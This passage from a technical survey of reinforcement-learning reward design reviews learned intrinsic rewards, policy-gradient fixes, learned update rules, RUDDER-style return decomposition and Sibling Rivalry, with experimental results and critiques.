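It then picks actions at random, strongly favouring those with high Q-values. It ignores anything beyond depth d.

The planning procedure turns a reward into behaviour, so the parameters of the reward are also, indirectly, parameters of the policy. Sorg and colleagues could therefore use a policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. They called the result policy gradient for reward design. At each step:

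1. The agent plans with its current reward and acts.
2. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each reward parameter would have changed the probability of that action. It adds the answer to a running record, in which older steps gradually fade.
3. The designer's task reward arrives. The algorithm multiplies it by the record and moves the reward parameters by a small fraction of the result.

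When task reward arrives soon after certain choices, the algorithm strengthens the parts of the agent's reward that made those choices likely. Sorg and colleagues proved that the parameters converge, typically to a local optimum of U.

Their main experiment simulated a bird looking for worms on a 3×3 grid. The rows are dead-end corridors with walls between them, and the worm is always at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The task reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. If every move succeeded, the bird would need an average of 5⅓ moves to reach the next worm and one step to eat it, so it could eat at most about 0.16 worms per step. One move in ten fails, so the true maximum is a little lower.

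Food is never more than six steps away, so a planner with a depth of 6 always looks far enough ahead to find it. A planner with a depth of 3 that uses the task reward predicts no reward from any action until a worm is within three steps, so it moves at random until then.

Sorg and colleagues tried two forms of learned reward. One was a table with a number for each combination of situation and action. The other had only four weights: one for the task reward, one constant, and two that could reward the bird for places and actions it had not tried recently. They ran 130 trials of 5,000 steps for each setting and plotted worms eaten per step.

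| Planning depth | Task reward | Learned table | Learned reward with four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Below the best rate | Approaches the best rate | Improves but stays below the best rate |
| 3–5 | Below the best rate | Approaches the best rate | Reaches the best rate, faster than the table |
| 6 | Best rate | No gain | No gain |

The unlimited planner gained nothing and every limited planner improved, which fits the theory. But the reward table is so flexible that it can make a planner of any depth follow any policy. At depth 0, the Q-value is the reward, so the algorithm is ordinary policy gradient. Success with the table therefore shows only that a reward can store a good policy.

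The four-weight reward is better evidence, because it cannot store a route to each worm. It can only reward the bird for going to places it has not visited for a while, and the planner has to find the worm once the bird is close. A planner with a depth of 3 and this reward did as well as one with a depth of 6.

In other experiments, the agent had flawed knowledge as well as limited foresight. In one, the bird's model left out the walls. Agents of every planning depth still learned to behave well with the table of rewards, but they took more than ten times as long, and those that planned furthest ahead learned slowest. In another, the bird could detect a worm only when it was on the same square. With the task reward, agents that planned did worse than those that did not. With the four-weight reward, all the agents improved, and those that planned improved most.

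### Value estimates at the end of the search

Chess programs have long used a simpler way to deal with limited search depth. They search a few moves ahead, then add an estimate of how good each final position is. If this works, the reward doesn't need to change. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compared this approach with changing the reward.

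They proved that adding an estimate L at the end of a search is equivalent to potential-based shaping with L as the potential, because the two differ only by the estimate for the starting state, which is the same for every plan. If limited depth is the planner's only flaw, the optimal value function is a perfect estimate, and no learned reward can do better.

In a large environment, practical planners also cannot consider every outcome of every action, so they sample a few. This makes their estimates noisy, and a planner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic. These errors arise at every level of the search, but a final estimate corrects only those at the last level. Two paths that begin and end in the same states get the same correction, even if the planner badly misjudges one of them along the way. A general reward can adjust each step separately.

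Sorg and colleagues tested this in random 5×5 mazes with eight pits. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a pit sent it back to the start. One move in five went sideways instead of in the chosen direction. The planner sampled only two outcomes for each action, and its search depth ranged from one to four.

With learned rewards, the agents came close to the best possible behaviour and did better than with learned final estimates at every search depth. They even did better than agents that used the exact optimal values at the end of the search. With those values, looking one step ahead worked better than looking three steps ahead, because the deeper search accumulated more sampling errors.

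They then removed the random sideways moves and used UCT, a planner that simulates 100 possible futures before each move and concentrates on the promising ones. Its early simulations include many bad moves, which distort its value estimates. Learned rewards again came close to the best behaviour at every depth, while final estimates became less effective as the search went deeper.

The mazes were small enough for the learned reward to be a table with a separate entry for every transition. A table of final value estimates has only one number per state, so the learned reward had far more freedom to fit each maze. In a large problem, the reward would have to be compact, and the bird experiment showed that some compact rewards fail at small search depths. It therefore makes sense to try a value estimate first and turn to a learned reward if the planner's errors occur in the middle of its search.

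### Learning a policy and a reward together

In these planning experiments, the learned reward was the main thing that improved with experience. Most modern agents have no planner and learn their policy directly, so the effect of a reward is harder to trace because it changes the policy's updates, which then change what the agent does later. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced a way to calculate that effect.

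Their agent contains a policy network with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η. Each round has two updates:

θ′ = θ + α × the gradient of the return from (task reward + λ × learned reward)

η′ = η + β × (the gradient of the task return at θ′) × (the effect of η on θ′).

The step sizes are α and β, and λ is the weight of the learned reward. The policy is trained on both rewards, but the reward network is trained only on the task return. The product in the second line comes from the chain rule, because η affects the task return through the updated policy.

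Suppose an agent in the budget example happens to wait and then buys the better item. Following the task gradient makes waiting more likely. A higher learned reward for waiting would have pushed the policy further in that direction, so the second update raises that reward. To save time, Zheng and colleagues used the same episode for both updates and corrected for its having come from the older policy.

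They tested the method on 15 Atari video games, adding the learned reward to A2C, a standard learning algorithm. The agents with the learned reward did better than plain A2C on all 15 games. On nine of them, the gain was more than 10% on a scale based on human scores. On all but two games, the agents with the learned reward also beat agents that received a small fixed bonus for every step they stayed alive.

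These gains probably overstate how much the method helps. Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward on each game and reported the best, while plain A2C ran with its usual settings. With only five runs per setting, the best of 24 would look somewhat better than the baseline even if the learned reward had no effect. They also chose games on which A2C learned well but slowly, which left room for improvement.

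A second test is more convincing because Zheng and colleagues did not tune the learned reward for each task. It used five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and another standard algorithm, PPO. They made the task harder by accumulating the task reward and delivering it only every 20 steps. Over ten runs per robot, the learned reward clearly improved performance on four of the five robots, but worsened it on Ant, a four-legged robot.

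They also trained policies on the learned reward alone. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, Hopper did worse and HalfCheetah did better. A simple bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it would not have rewarded the robots for moving forward. The reward network had evidently learned much of the task from the delayed rewards.

### Looking only one update ahead

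The 2018 method measures how a change in the reward affects the next policy update. A reward that helps at first may still leave the policy performing badly after thousands of updates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) criticises such methods because one or a few updates do not fully show where learning will end up. Its own method, BARFI, trains the policy until it settles, then calculates how a small change in the reward would change the settled policy.

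BARFI learns how much weight to give the task reward and a hint written by the designer. It also applies a penalty proportional to the agent's discount factor. This penalty favors rewards under which even a short-sighted agent does well on the task, which is close to designing a reward for an agent without foresight.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright and the highest score is 500. When the hint rewarded copying a good policy, BARFI scored 487, slightly below the 499 from simply adding the hint to the task reward. When the hint rewarded copying a bad policy, simply adding it scored 9, while BARFI still scored 476 because it learned the weights.

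In a grid world, the designer gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and, as a hint, 50 for passing through the centre. An agent trained on the sum could collect the 50 repeatedly by circling around the centre. BARFI learned a reward that penalised entering the centre. This correction depends on the task reward being right, because BARFI evaluates every hint against it.

### A reward for a whole lifetime of learning

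Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, found that the 2018 method was short-sighted in another way, because it evaluated the learned reward by the return of a single episode. An agent may need to accept a lower return in one episode to learn something useful for the next hundred, and a method that counts only the current episode penalizes this.

In one task, an agent can collect one of three objects. Object C is always worth between 0 and 0.5, while object A can be worth anything from −1 to 1. Each object's value stays the same for many episodes. The agent may lose up to 1 by trying A once, but it may also discover that A is worth far more than C for all the remaining episodes.

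Zheng and colleagues therefore judged the reward by the lifetime return, the task reward the agent collects over all of its training. They trained the reward network over many simulated lifetimes. Each lifetime began with a new task and a policy with random parameters, so only the reward network carried over. The network also had a memory of everything earlier in the lifetime. Since they could not calculate the effects of thousands of policy updates exactly, they used a second network to estimate the task reward still to come.

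Their simplest task was Empty Rooms. The agent searches a grid for an invisible goal, which stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves for the next lifetime. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with four alternatives:

- the task reward, with a policy trained to maximise the return of each episode
- the task reward, with a policy trained to maximise the lifetime return
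- the task reward plus a bonus for rarely visited places
- the task reward plus a curiosity bonus for surprising observations.

Agents trained on the learned reward found the goal and settled on it sooner than agents trained on the task reward or the bonus for rarely visited places. The reward network had learned to reward the agent for entering new squares until it found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. Both hand-designed bonuses kept rewarding exploration after the goal was found, which hindered the agents. In a harder task, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. An agent trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box, while one trained on the learned reward behaved nearly optimally.

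The comparison gives the learned reward an advantage, because its network had already been trained on many similar tasks and the alternatives had not. Zheng and colleagues also tested two methods that have the same advantage but carry over a policy instead of a reward. The learned reward did better than one of these, MAML, but worse than the other, RL², mainly because the RL² agents had already learned to move around instead of starting with random behaviour.

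The learned reward had an advantage over carried-over policies when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues swapped the effects of the left and right actions, and of up and down. New agents still learned well from the old reward because it scores the places an agent reaches rather than the actions it takes. The carried-over policies did badly because they had learned which actions to take before the swap. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves. It worked for agents that used Q-learning too, although Zheng and colleagues had developed it with a different algorithm.

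They then tested which parts of the design mattered. Removing the reward network's memory hurt performance badly. Replacing the lifetime return with a single episode's return hurt performance in three of the four tasks they examined. They report no such loss in Empty Rooms, where finding the goal brings reward in the same episode. These results support their criticism of the 2018 method, but only for tasks in which giving up reward now leads to more reward in later episodes.

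### Repairing the optimiser instead

If an agent gets stuck because of the way it learns, the designer can also fix the learning algorithm instead of the reward. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) traces many failures to the policy gradient itself. The standard gradient measures the effect of changing the action at one step and then returning to the current policy. A plan that increases reward only after several changed actions in a row therefore contributes nothing to the gradient.

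Their two-path grid shows how this goes wrong. An agent starts at the bottom of a grid with three columns and five rows and moves up one row at each step. It chooses only whether to go left, straight on or right. The example uses costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better:

- The left column has a cost of −2 in the third row and −5 for every step the agent spends in the top corner.
- The right column has a cost of 1 in the second row, −15 in the third and −20 for every step in the top corner.
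- Every middle square above the start costs 10.

With a discount factor of 0.9, always going left has a total cost of −34.43, and always going right has a lower total cost of −142.47. Policy gradient can still get stuck on the left, even though its objective is far-sighted and correct, because every single change to the policy looks worse. If the agent goes right once and then returns to its usual policy, it incurs a cost of 1, then a cost of 10 as it walks back through the middle column, and ends up in the left corner as before. The total cost is then −23.81, which is higher than if it had always gone left.

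DeWeese and Qu change how the agent tries out actions. In their k-step policy gradient, the agent picks a complete policy, such as "always go right", and follows it for k steps before picking again. From the starting square, going right for two steps already beats the old policy. However, the gradient averages over all the squares the stuck agent visits and gives most of the weight to the top left corner, where going across has a high cost. On average, trying "always right" raises the cost by 12.6 when k is 1, by 11.3 when k is 2 and by 0.7 when k is 3. When k is 4, it lowers the cost by 10.1, and the agent can escape.

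They also prove that any point where the method can get stuck has a cost within 8γ^k g/(1 − γ) of the best fixed policy, where g is the largest cost or benefit of a single step. The bound shrinks quickly as k grows, but it is loose. For this grid, it rules out the left path only when k is at least 26, although four steps are enough in practice.

Repairing the optimiser avoids the main danger of a learned reward, since the agent never has a second objective that could be wrong. It also addresses a case that the 2018 reward-learning method handles poorly. That method multiplies every change to the reward by the gradient of the task return, so where this gradient is zero, the reward network also stops learning. The policy may still drift because of rewards the network has already learned, but nothing steers it towards the better path.

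So far, the evidence for k-step gradients consists of proofs and small examples in which the designer knows exactly how the environment works. DeWeese and Qu leave unknown environments to future work. Longer trials also take more computation, and the number of complete policies to try grows very quickly with problem size. Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards have weaker guarantees but have worked on video games and simulated robots.

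### Learning the whole update rule

Researchers have since gone further and had a program learn the entire rule by which an agent updates itself. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program could find its own replacements for basic ideas such as the value function. They developed their rule only on toy tasks, but agents that used it still learned to play Atari games reasonably well.

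Its successor is DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind present in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). A neural network takes an agent's experience as input and sets targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Nobody specifies what some of these predictions should mean. Oh and colleagues found that they captured events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be, so the update rule had acquired some foresight.

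According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the first version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on Atari, more than any hand-designed rule. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games not used in its development. A later version, Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments and did better.

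A learned update rule determines how each experience changes the policy, so it can do everything a learned reward does. It is more powerful than a learned reward but harder to inspect. The task reward still measures success. Zheng and colleagues could mark the squares their network rewarded on a map of Empty Rooms, but a complete update rule can't be shown in such a simple picture.

The methods for finding such rules are still changing. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between these methods. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to search for rules written as runnable programs, which people can read.

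A rule that works for a single agent may still be short-sighted when other agents are involved. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The agent had become slightly worse, and the team's improvement came from the partner and from behavior that worked only for that pair.

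With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method for teams. It also depended less on a familiar partner in the cooking game Overcooked. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 10.0 for Disco103. Luo and Li attribute part of the remaining weakness to the fact that the rule does not account for how an agent's current update will change what its partner learns later.

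## Spreading a delayed payoff back over the actions that earned it

Tuning a reward to one agent changes how much that agent earns for each kind of behaviour. A designer can also keep each episode's total reward the same and change only when the agent receives it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to work out this timing in *RUDDER*, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards".

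"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" introduces the problem with the example of someone who repairs and sells pocket watches and wants to know which brands are worth repairing. The seller knows the price of a watch but learns the full cost only after delivery, and bad weather can make a sensible repair look like a loss. A seller who could identify and exclude the cost of bad weather would need far fewer sales to judge the repair itself. RUDDER's network learns to make such corrections from finished episodes.

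### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

An agent can estimate Q-values step by step or from whole episodes, and delay harms both methods.

Q-learning passes reward information back one step at a time, so a reward at the end of an episode at first changes only the last estimate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider an agent whose estimates all start at 0 and whose only reward comes at the end. The estimate i steps before the last one changes no sooner than i episodes later, and its first change is α^(i+1) times the reward, where α is the learning rate, the fraction of each error that the agent corrects. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 150, the first change to the estimate ten steps before the last one is 0.0000000015. Later episodes add to it, but the early estimates stay biased for a long time because they leave out most of the late reward.

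Eligibility traces speed this up by updating earlier steps at the same time. The update shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back, where λ is a setting below 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, an action 18 steps before the reward gets 15% of the update.

Monte Carlo estimates avoid this bias because they average the returns of whole episodes, so a late reward counts toward every earlier action at once. But each return also depends on all the chance events after the action. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and later chance events give the return a standard deviation of 10. The agent then needs about 800 episodes with each action before the difference is twice its standard error. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that a noisy late reward disturbs the estimates of more earlier states as the delay grows. The number of affected states grows exponentially for short delays, then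 linearly for long ones, because by then the noise reaches nearly every state at each earlier step.

### Turning predictions into rewards

RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads an episode one step at a time and can store events in its memory. The method has three parts:

1. The network trains on finished episodes. At every step, it predicts the episode's total reward from what has happened so far.
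2. The agent's new reward for a step is the prediction after that step minus the prediction before it.
3. When the episode ends, the agent receives one more reward, equal to the actual total minus the last prediction.

If an agent needs a key to reach a treasure, picking up the key raises the network's prediction of the total reward, so the agent receives a reward at that moment. When the agent reaches the treasure, the network has already predicted it, so the agent receives little additional reward.

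As with shaping potentials, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the last reward corrects any remaining error. Every episode therefore keeps its original total, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies stay the same, even if the network predicts badly. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state. RewardNet, the advertising system, also labels steps by an episode's return, but it lacks this guarantee because it gives each step a whole return instead of a share.

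The argument requires a discount factor of 1, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume. If the agent discounts later rewards, moving a reward to an earlier step makes it count for more, and the ranking of policies can change.

Keeping the total does not by itself make learning faster, since paying everything at the end also keeps it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define an ideal redistribution as one after which the agent never expects any further reward, whatever it has just done. They prove that this happens exactly when

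expected new reward for step t = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where q is the Q-value in the original task under the agent's current policy. Each step then earns the change it causes in the expected return. Because the original task pays nothing before the end, today's Q-value already equals the average of tomorrow's. The expected change from any later step is therefore zero.

As with the ideal shaped reward, the agent then doesn't need to look ahead. It can average the immediate reward for each action in each state and choose the action with the highest average. These averages differ from the original Q-values by an amount that depends only on the state, so they rank the actions within each state in the same order.

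The condition depends on the current policy, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to prove the combined system reaches the best policy, because it may settle on a stable but worse one.

A network can also predict the total correctly without identifying which action mattered. In the treasure task, the agent's state shows at every step whether it has the key, so the network could predict the total from the final state without using the pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the difference between successive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that event in memory.

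The RUDDER project began four years earlier with an unsuccessful attempt to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function. In one task, RUDDER found the solution while the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as values. Two successive predictions tend to contain nearly the same error, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it.

### The Trace-Back task

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the Trace-Back task to test how quickly an agent can learn which early moves earned a late reward. The agent starts in the middle of a 15×15 grid and makes 20 moves. After the second move, it moves at random regardless of the actions it chooses. If it first goes up and then right, it loses 50 on the second move and receives 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Otherwise, it receives 50 on the second move and nothing more.

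An agent that looks only at the immediate reward values the wrong second move 100 points above the right one. To correct this, Q-learning has to pass the delayed 150-point payoff back through 18 random moves, which lead through different squares in each episode.

Suppose that the agent still chooses its first two moves at random from the four directions and that the network predicts perfectly. After a move up, the agent has a one-in-four chance of going right, so the expected total is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5. After any other first move it is 50. If the prediction counts as 0 before the first move, the rewards are:

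| Opening | Original reward, move 2 | Original reward, end | New reward, move 1 | New reward, move 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | −50 | 150 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Up, then another direction | 50 | 0 | 62.5 | −12.5 | 50 |
| Any other first move | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Going right on the second move now looks better by 50 points instead of worse by 100, and going up on the first move also gets a higher reward than its alternatives. The random drift gets no credit because it doesn't affect the total. As the agent improves, credit shifts towards the first move. Once the agent goes right nine times out of ten after going up, the first move gets 95 points and the second gets 5.

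With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,000 to 1,200 episodes to reach 90% of the best return, while Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000. Increasing the delay from 10 to 20 steps roughly quadrupled Q-learning's learning time but hardly changed RUDDER's. In a variant with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, RUDDER again learned much faster than PPO alone.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo learning out of this comparison, although they note that it solves the task very quickly. Only the first two moves affect the total reward, so the later drift adds no noise to whole-episode returns. Trace-Back is evidence against passing rewards back one step at a time, but it doesn't show that RUDDER is better than simply averaging those returns.

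The task is also meant to expose a weakness of potential-based shaping. At a delay of 20, ordinary shaping needed at least 170,000 episodes. Look-back advice, a version whose potential also depends on the action, needed about 36,000 at best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain that shaping keeps the original late reward, which the agent still has to propagate back to the earlier actions that earned it.

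A good potential can cancel the late reward, so that explanation is too broad. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses such a potential to train conversational agents. It sets the potential to 0 before the first turn and after the last, so the final turn earns the outcome minus the credit that earlier turns received. RUDDER's three-part formula has the same form, with the network's prediction as the potential.

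The slow results in Trace-Back are probably due in large part to the choice of potentials. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried three, all computed from RUDDER's output, and none was the original reward still to come. One was the predicted total, which also counts the 50 points the agent has just gained or lost. With this potential, the wrong second move is still 50 points ahead after a move up. A potential equal to the reward still to come would be 150 after the right opening and 0 after any other, so the right second move would lead by 50 points, as it does with RUDDER. The experiment shows that a designer needs to choose the potential carefully, and RUDDER's advantage is that it can learn a suitable one.

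### A bomb and a noisy choice

A second task tests whether an agent can resist small, steady rewards. On a 31×31 grid, the agent can defuse a bomb and then run away, or run away at once. It gets a small reward for each move away from the bomb and a small penalty for each move towards it. If it has visited the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 at the end. Defusing the bomb is better on average, but the agent cannot tell until it has estimated the late reward fairly accurately at many squares.

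RUDDER learned faster than Q-learning, Monte Carlo learning and Monte Carlo tree search (which plans by simulating many possible futures) at every delay. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from learning the redistribution, because the main text describes an LSTM that learns it, while the appendix describes the redistribution in this task as the optimal one.

The third task, the Choice, resembles the watch-repair problem. The agent's first action determines whether it earns a bonus. It then moves at random between two kinds of state, and every visit to a "charged" state changes the final reward. These changes average out to zero, but in a single episode they can hide the bonus. RUDDER's network can learn how much a visit to a charged state changes the final reward and assign that amount to the visit, which leaves the first action with credit close to its real effect.

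| Method | Episodes needed, delay 10 | Delay 20 | Delay 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,667 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 41,922 |
| Q-learning with eligibility traces | 66,141 | 171,572 | 305,894 |

The strongest evidence for RUDDER comes from The Choice, where it also beats Monte Carlo learning by a wide margin. At a delay of 30, RUDDER needed less than a tenth as many episodes as Monte Carlo learning.

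RUDDER's speed advantage over its rivals on the Choice is large and increases with the delay, but more slowly than the exponential growth Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. Exponential growth would multiply the rivals' learning time by the same factor for every ten extra steps of delay. Q-learning's time grew by a factor of 2.6 from 10 to 20 steps and by only 1.8 from 20 to 30, while Monte Carlo's grew roughly in proportion to the delay.

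### Results on Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues then added RUDDER to PPO and trained it on 52 Atari games. The plain PPO agents used the same settings and exploration strategy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the redistributed reward fairly well. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and finished with the higher score in 29, while plain PPO did better on each measure in the remaining games.

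Over the whole set, this is weak evidence of an improvement. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still win at least 29 of 52 games about a quarter of the time by chance. The case for it rests on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because their rewards come late:

| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
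| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

The RUDDER paper also reports where the new rewards fell. In Bowling, the agent normally scores only after a turn of more than 200 frames, but RUDDER rewarded the moves that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, it rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and then for approaching the treasure, and in Seaquest for surfacing for oxygen. This supports the explanation that better credit assignment raised the scores.

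The size of the gains is less certain, because each score comes from only three training runs. In Solaris, plain PPO averaged 1,393 over training and ended at 616. RUDDER's final score is almost three times PPO's final score, but its average over training, 1,918, is only 38% higher than PPO's.

Learned rewards hurt performance in other games. In Hero, RUDDER's final score was 15,068, against 32,383 for plain PPO, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute the loss to spurious rewards from wrong predictions. They had tried to prevent this by blending the original and redistributed rewards, and by giving the redistributed reward no weight when the network's error exceeded a fifth of the largest possible error. The network learned too slowly in Breakout and overfitted to the first levels in Q*bert. Both agents scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where finding any reward is difficult, so RUDDER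 had no payoff to redistribute.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues list similar limits. Redistribution can introduce spurious rewards that interfere with learning, and LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. In the Atari games, the researchers worked with chunks of about 500 steps instead of complete games. They also warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, because training the network takes extra time.

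### Fewer examples and longer episodes

An LSTM needs many examples of success, which an agent rarely has in a hard task. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share. The method converts a few successful demonstrations into sequences of events and lines these up to find the events that recur in the same order. The agent earns a reward when its next event improves its sequence's match to this common pattern.

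In a simple task where the agent had to collect a key and open a chest, alignment gave above-average reward to 96% of the important steps, while the LSTM did so for 46%. The comparison used two, five or ten training episodes.

Patil and colleagues also tested the method in the video game Minecraft, where the agent was rewarded only for mining a diamond. They aligned the ten shortest successful human demonstrations. Redistribution divided the task into 31 parts, and they trained a separate agent for each. The complete system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. Because an attempt succeeds only if all 31 parts do, this corresponds to an average success rate of about 80% per part (0.8^31 ≈ 0.001). At 50% per part, the system would obtain a diamond in less than one in a billion attempts.

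Alignment fails if the demonstrations follow different strategies and share no events. The agent then receives all its reward at the end, as in the original task, so the method doesn't help, but the best policy stays the same.

Another approach fits a reward to each state and action directly, without predicting the total at every step. The program adjusts these rewards until their sum over an episode is as close as possible to the actual return. This takes a lot of computation for long episodes because every update involves every step. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren et al., 2022) instead estimates the sum from a random sample of steps.

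*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) places this method between the full fit and a much simpler method that spreads an episode's return evenly over its steps. A larger sample makes the fit more accurate but takes more computation. The fitted rewards rarely add up to exactly the return, so the best policy may change unless the designer adds a final correction like RUDDER's.

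*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also estimates how uncertain each fitted reward is. The paper compares this approach with only one other, the random-sample method, on six simulated walking and swimming tasks that give a reward only at the end.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) decides where the reward should go by building a graph of which events explain which others. It moves reward to the events that explain the outcome, keeping the total the same. If another event explains one of those, part of the reward moves further back to it.

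*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's condition to language models that write out their reasoning. A passage earns more credit if it raises the model's own probability of producing a reference solution and its answer. On four of five test sets, this did better than giving every passage equal credit, and on the fifth it did slightly worse. It took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation and required a reference solution.

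### The watch-repair problem, rerun

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, returned to the watch-repair problem with a rival to RUDDER. The agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch. Its actions over the next 50 steps have no effect, but chance events during transport change the final payment. Given the published prices and costs, a repair on average gains about 3.5 for two of the brands and loses about 1.5 for the other two. The transport events alone give the payment a standard deviation of about 11, so a single sale is weak evidence of whether the decision was right.

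Selvakumar's method, which needs no neural network, first tests which parts of the state the agent controls. It counts how often each part changes after each action and applies a standard statistical test to the difference. In this task, only the record of whether the watch has been repaired depends on the action. The method then treats the repair decision as the one that matters and averages the complete return for each combination of brand and choice.

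Over 20 runs each, RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to make the right decision 95% of the time, and the new method took 1,532. RUDDER's runs ranged from 1,603 to 10,936 episodes. The new method took between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes in 19 runs and 7,757 in the other. The difference is statistically significant and shows that a learned predictor can be an unnecessarily slow way to find a single important decision.

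Selvakumar's comparison does not show that the test for control made the method faster, because it left out plain Monte Carlo learning, which also averages whole-episode returns. When the agent decides, no transport events have happened yet, so a simple table of average returns could pool the same episodes. The test would matter more in a task where irrelevant details already differed at that point.

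Selvakumar also tried the idea on AppWorld, a benchmark in which language-model agents complete everyday tasks by operating apps. The statistical test is impractical there because the state is free text, so the second version instead gives extra credit to steps that change something in an app, especially those whose results resemble the final result. Selvakumar compared this version with LOOP, which gives every word in an attempt the same credit, and neither agent used RUDDER.

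The success rate at the end of training was 0.354 with LOOP and 0.458 with the extra credit. Selvakumar had the resources for only one run of each and warns against treating the difference as confirmed. Each training step used 48 attempts, so the two rates correspond to 17 and 22 successes. A difference of five could easily arise by chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

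## Hand-written progress rewards in games and robot control

RUDDER needs finished episodes to determine which actions deserve credit. Many designers instead write a formula that rewards visible progress, such as moving closer to a target, scoring points or grasping a handle. These rewards take little computation and are available at many steps, but an agent trained on them may stand still or go in circles. As with the pits in the teaching grid, this happens either because the agent has not found the better behaviour or because the reward itself favours the worse one.

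### A dead end close to the goal

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks in which the agent must finish an episode within a small distance of a goal. The sparse reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An obvious dense version replaces the 0 with minus the remaining distance, so an attempt that ends 2 units from the goal scores −2. Only success gives a positive score, so the best policy is still to reach the goal.

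The agent can get stuck when the route to the goal first leads away from it. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, an agent that stops at the wall scores better than one that has walked halfway around it, so stopping is a local optimum. Trott and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on this reward in a two-dimensional maze. In all five runs, the agent settled in a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal.

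Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, has the agent make two attempts with the same start and goal. Each attempt treats the other's endpoint as a place to avoid. Success still scores 1, and a failed attempt scores

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other attempt's endpoint).

As an invented example, suppose a dead end lies 2 units from the goal. If both attempts end there, the distance between them is 0 and each scores −2. If one ends 3 units from the goal and 4 from the dead end, it scores 0, because −3 + 4 = 1 is above the cap of 0. The plain distance reward would have given it −3, which is worse than the −2 for staying in the dead end. The algorithm also usually ignores the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt succeeded or the two endpoints nearly coincide.

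Once the agent succeeds regularly, the other attempt ends at the goal. The two distances then cancel, a failed attempt scores about 0, and the agent learns from the sparse reward again.

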